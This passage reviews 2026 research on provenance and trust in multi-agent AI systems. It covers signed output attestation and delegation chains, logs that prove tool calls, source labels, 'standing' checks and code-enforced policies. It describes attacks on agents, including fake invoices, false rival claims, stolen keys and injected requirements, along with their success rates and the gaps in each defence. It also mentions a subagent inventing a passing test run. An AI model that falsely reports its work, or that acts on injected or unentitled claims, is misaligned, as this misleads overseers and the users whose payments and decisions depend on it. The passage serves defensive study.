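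Budzyn and colleagues leave credentials off the ledger because its entries are hard to delete. The ledger does hold the agents' public keys, and anyone who could replace an agent's key there could impersonate the agent. This makes the ledger a root of trust for the keys that agents use to connect. Budzyn and colleagues accept this, although they state earlier that the ledger is not the root of trust.

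Their ledger is permissioned, meaning only approved members can help run it. This spreads control across several organisations, but they still have to agree on who may join and whose credentials count. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker concentrates control, since anyone who obtains its secret can create a token for any agent. That may be acceptable inside one company, which already controls its own agents. But two competitors whose agents trade with each other would have to agree on which of them, or which third party, should run the broker.

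## Proving where an output came from

A delegation token can show that a subagent had permission to pay a driver $62, but not which agent came up with the price. If the payment is wrong, investigators need to know which agent released the figure and who gave it the job. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes signed evidence of both.

### Two layers of evidence

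In the first layer, the software that runs an agent computes a hash, or checksum, of each output the agent releases. It signs the hash together with the name of the deployer (the company that hosts the agent), an expiry time and a single-use random number. The agent's model has no access to the signing key and fills in none of the signed fields. A recipient can recompute the hash from the bytes it received and compare it with the signed hash.

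The second layer covers delegation. Each record contains its depth in the chain and a reference to the record of the parent, the agent that handed out the work. Software called a verifier checks these references from the first agent to the last. If someone removes a record from the middle, the next record's reference no longer matches, and if someone presents a shortened chain, its length doesn't match the recorded depth.

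The evidence is reliable only if four components work as they should:

- The deployer's software signs exactly the bytes that the agent released.
- The signing key stays secret.
- The registry of deployers' public keys keeps impostors out.
- The verifier applies every check.

The scheme should detect altered outputs, replayed records, and cut or rearranged chains even if the models, the tools and the network are all hostile. A verifier can detect replays only if it stores the numbers it has already received. The scheme does not cover registries where attackers can enrol themselves or the theft of both deployers' keys, and it does not prevent prompt injection. The prototype doesn't check the order in which an agent released its outputs.

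### A figure on its way to a payment

Suppose an orchestrator asks another company's research agent how much a user owes a supplier, and the research agent answers $1,240. The orchestrator quotes the figure to a payment agent and forwards the original answer with its signed records. The payment agent's harness checks the records before the agent pays the supplier.

| What goes wrong | What the check finds |
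|---|---|
| Someone changes the research agent's answer to $9,240 in transit | The hash doesn't match |
| Someone resends last month's answer | The record has expired, or the verifier has seen its number before |
| Someone hides a firm that the work passed through | The next record's reference doesn't match |
| A stranger's agent claims that the orchestrator hired it | The signature of the orchestrator's deployer is missing |
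| The orchestrator misquotes the answer as $9,240 | Nothing, unless the harness compares the quote with the original |
| The research agent takes $9,240 from a fake invoice | Nothing |

In the last case, the signature is valid because the research agent did release that figure, and its deployer can sign a false figure as easily as a true one. An investigator can still use the signature to establish who released the $9,240 figure, and other companies can then stop accepting that deployer's key.

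### One stolen key

Liu and Yu compared three ways of recording the chain. In the first two, only the deployer of the child, the agent that receives the work, signs the link to the parent. The first stores a hash of the parent's record, and the second stores a single hash that summarises all the earlier records. In the third, the parent's deployer must also sign the link.

In tests with secret keys, all three rejected all 27,000 invalid chains. The alterations came from a fixed list, so the result mainly confirms that the software applies its own rules.

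The designs differ once a thief has the child's key. The thief can attach a record to any parent record it can see. The first two designs accept the link, but the third rejects it because the parent's signature is missing. A thief who answers a job that the orchestrator actually assigned could presumably still get that signature. All three designs also let the thief rewrite a series of records that belong entirely to the compromised deployer.

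Delegation requires two signatures, so it fails if the parent's deployer is offline. The added delay is small. In a live test, one agent found another through its A2A card, and the second agent called an MCP tool and wrote an answer with a local model. All 30 tasks passed verification and took 813 milliseconds on average, 42 more than without any evidence. The simpler single-signature design took 826 milliseconds despite doing less work, so some of these differences are probably noise. In a separate test on Amazon's cloud, all 1,000 valid chains passed. Issuing the evidence took about 4 milliseconds and verifying it took about 5, but that test left out encrypted connections and the model.

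### Records that the agent cannot write

The value of a signature also depends on who holds the key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) compares schemes for signed receipts in which the signer is the agent's platform, the agent itself, or a proxy between the agent and its tools. If the agent signs its own receipts, a hijacked agent can sign false ones.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol to address false reports of work, like the invented test run of a subagent that couldn't get its code to pass. A separate service logs the agent's tool calls, and programs outside the agent's control run the important ones and report the results. An agent that claims "the tests passed" attaches the matching log entry. The receiver's software then marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never marks it as proven if it rests only on the agent's own report.

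In an experiment with 712 false messages, the receiver rejected 626, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted 10. Plain A2A has no such check and accepted all 712. Each of the ten messages that got through was backed by a genuine log entry showing that the tests had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed.

Ghosh designed both the protocol and the benchmark. The protocol also relies entirely on the honesty of the logging service. In the payment example, a log could prove that the research agent fetched an invoice from a certain address, but not that the invoice was correct.

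### Whether models use provenance

Many harnesses could show the model where each piece of information came from and let it decide what to believe. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on 450 tasks in which an agent chose its next action. They added one statement to the prompt and changed only its label, which described the source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external. The statement either supported the correct action or suggested a different one. None of the labels were forged, so the study did not test role spoofing.

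Five open models used a statement's label, but not reliably. Across the models, switching the label changed the tool or detail under test in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct answer, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that answer. Relabelling a competing statement as untrusted corrected an error in 4.0% of cases and introduced one in 1.2%.

These prompts also contained a written rule about which sources could determine the action. Without the rule, the models made errors in 15.9% of cases when the competing statement had a trusted label and 14.9% when it had an untrusted one. With the rule, the rates were 12.2% and 9.5%. The rule helped some models far more than others. For Mistral Small, the error rate with the untrusted label fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not improve.

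Unreliable information can also have no effect on an answer until better information is removed. In one task, the user had authorised two bags of luggage, but an old record said four. With both in the prompt, Qwen3-4B answered two. When the researchers removed the user's authorisation, it answered four, and when they removed the old record as well, it answered two again. A test with the complete prompt would have missed this weakness.

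Liao and colleagues built the tasks to contain conflicting information, so the rates don't estimate how often deployed agents fail. The models were also fairly small or old. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that labels on false search results had a similarly weak effect. Without labels, six models adopted the false answer 75.4% of the time. Labels naming Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X as the source lowered this only to 71.1–72.4%, even when the models were instructed to consider the source. A label rating the result's reliability as low brought it to 70.3%.

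In the same study, models also often relied on other agents' reports. On average, 14 models repeated a false claim from a subagent's summary 40.1% of the time.

### Who is entitled to make a claim

A correct source label can still leave out something important. *Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) studies agents that choose between two software packages after reading the publishers' descriptions. One publisher falsely states that the rival package is no longer being developed. The publisher uses its own account, gives the agents no instructions and signs its work correctly, so checks on identity and origin find nothing wrong.

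Louck and colleagues propose checking standing, meaning whether a speaker is entitled to make a claim about a particular subject. A publisher has standing to describe its own package but not to declare a competitor's package abandoned. The platform can also give others standing for particular kinds of claim, such as a security team for warnings about vulnerabilities. Software can compare the speaker with the subject because the catalogue records who published each description. It doesn't need to establish whether the competitor's package is really abandoned, which may be impossible from the catalogue alone.

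They first tried giving the model more information instead. The table shows how often Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still chose the attacker's package.

| What the harness did | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Named the publisher as the speaker | 72 of 72 |
| Also warned that nobody had checked such claims | 51 of 72 |
| Marked the sentence as unverified and not to be used | 3 of 72 |
| Removed the sentence | 0 of 72 |

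The model often repeated that a claim came from the publisher, then reasoned as if the claim were true. In another test, the attack still worked in 69 of 72 cases with a valid signature, and half the replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Proven model names may have had a similar effect in TrustFork.

The recommended defence removes a sentence only when the standing check flags it. It stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it, and changed none of 348 choices between honest packages. Results were weaker on a panel of 13 other models, where the attack succeeded 50.7% of the time. In 10.3% of those successful attacks, the model still chose the attacker's package after the sentence was removed, though in some of these cases it might have preferred that package anyway.

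A publisher with standing can still lie about its own package. The check would also remove genuine warnings from anyone the platform had not designated. Although the final comparison is a simple rule, a language model first has to identify what each claim in the prose is about, and it can miss or misread claims.

A standing rule could require the amount the payment agent pays to come from the supplier's own signed invoice, because the research agent is not entitled to set the supplier's price. This would block a fake invoice from someone else, but not an inflated invoice from the real supplier.

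### Enforcing provenance in code

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, describes systems that restrict how an agent uses information while it runs. CaMeL separates the steps of a task from the data the agent reads, and restricts how outside data can affect the agent's behaviour. Fides labels information by confidentiality and integrity, and enforces those labels.

*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) applies this idea to each detail of a tool call. Every value carries a list of its sources and a trust level. If an agent adds a delivery fee from a web page to a price from a signed invoice, the total keeps both sources and takes the lower trust level. Before the call runs, code checks each detail against the rule for that detail. For example, the rules might allow an invoice to supply the amount but require the payee to come from the user. A web page would then fail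 to redirect the payment even if it got the model to change the payee.

Values are difficult to trace through a language model. *AGATE* (2026) identifies two problems for checks that match content to its source: rewritten values and legitimate reuse of content. If a model rounds a figure or restates it in words, the check may fail to match it.

Some tasks also require the agent to act on untrusted information. Louck and colleagues tested CaMeL on choosing a package, where the package's name has to come from the catalogue. They wrote their own policies, because CaMeL does not come with any for package catalogues. A strict policy stopped every attack by refusing every choice, including all 348 honest ones. A permissive policy allowed every choice and stopped no attacks.

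*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared checks by a model with checks by code on the same runs. An orchestrator turned a user's request into a list of requirements, each with a quotation from the request and a rule that software could test. Code signed the list and later checked the agents' final decision against it. Qwen3-8B agents made 61 decisions that broke a requirement. Code caught 78.7% of them, and a model acting as checker caught 59.0%. Code also raised fewer false alarms. The other two models in the main study made too few such mistakes for a useful comparison.

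Signing the list kept teams from acting on a version altered in transit. When an intermediary altered an unsigned list, Qwen3-8B teams made a decision that violated the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs. With signed lists this never happened, because the software detected the change and stopped. But when an attacker added a line to the request before the orchestrator wrote the list, the code signed the corrupted version. The rate of harmful decisions rose from 14.6% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% for gpt-oss-20b and from 16.7% to 97.2% for Gemma 4 12B.

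Strict checks also prevented teams from completing legitimate tasks. Without an attacker, gpt-oss-20b teams completed 97.2% of tasks correctly with an ordinary structured message but only 63.9% with the signed list, mostly because the orchestrator often failed to produce a usable list. Chen and colleagues then designed further checks to run before signing. These blocked every harmful decision in the recorded attacks, though the researchers had written some of the rules with those attacks in mind. They also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for Gemma 4 12B.
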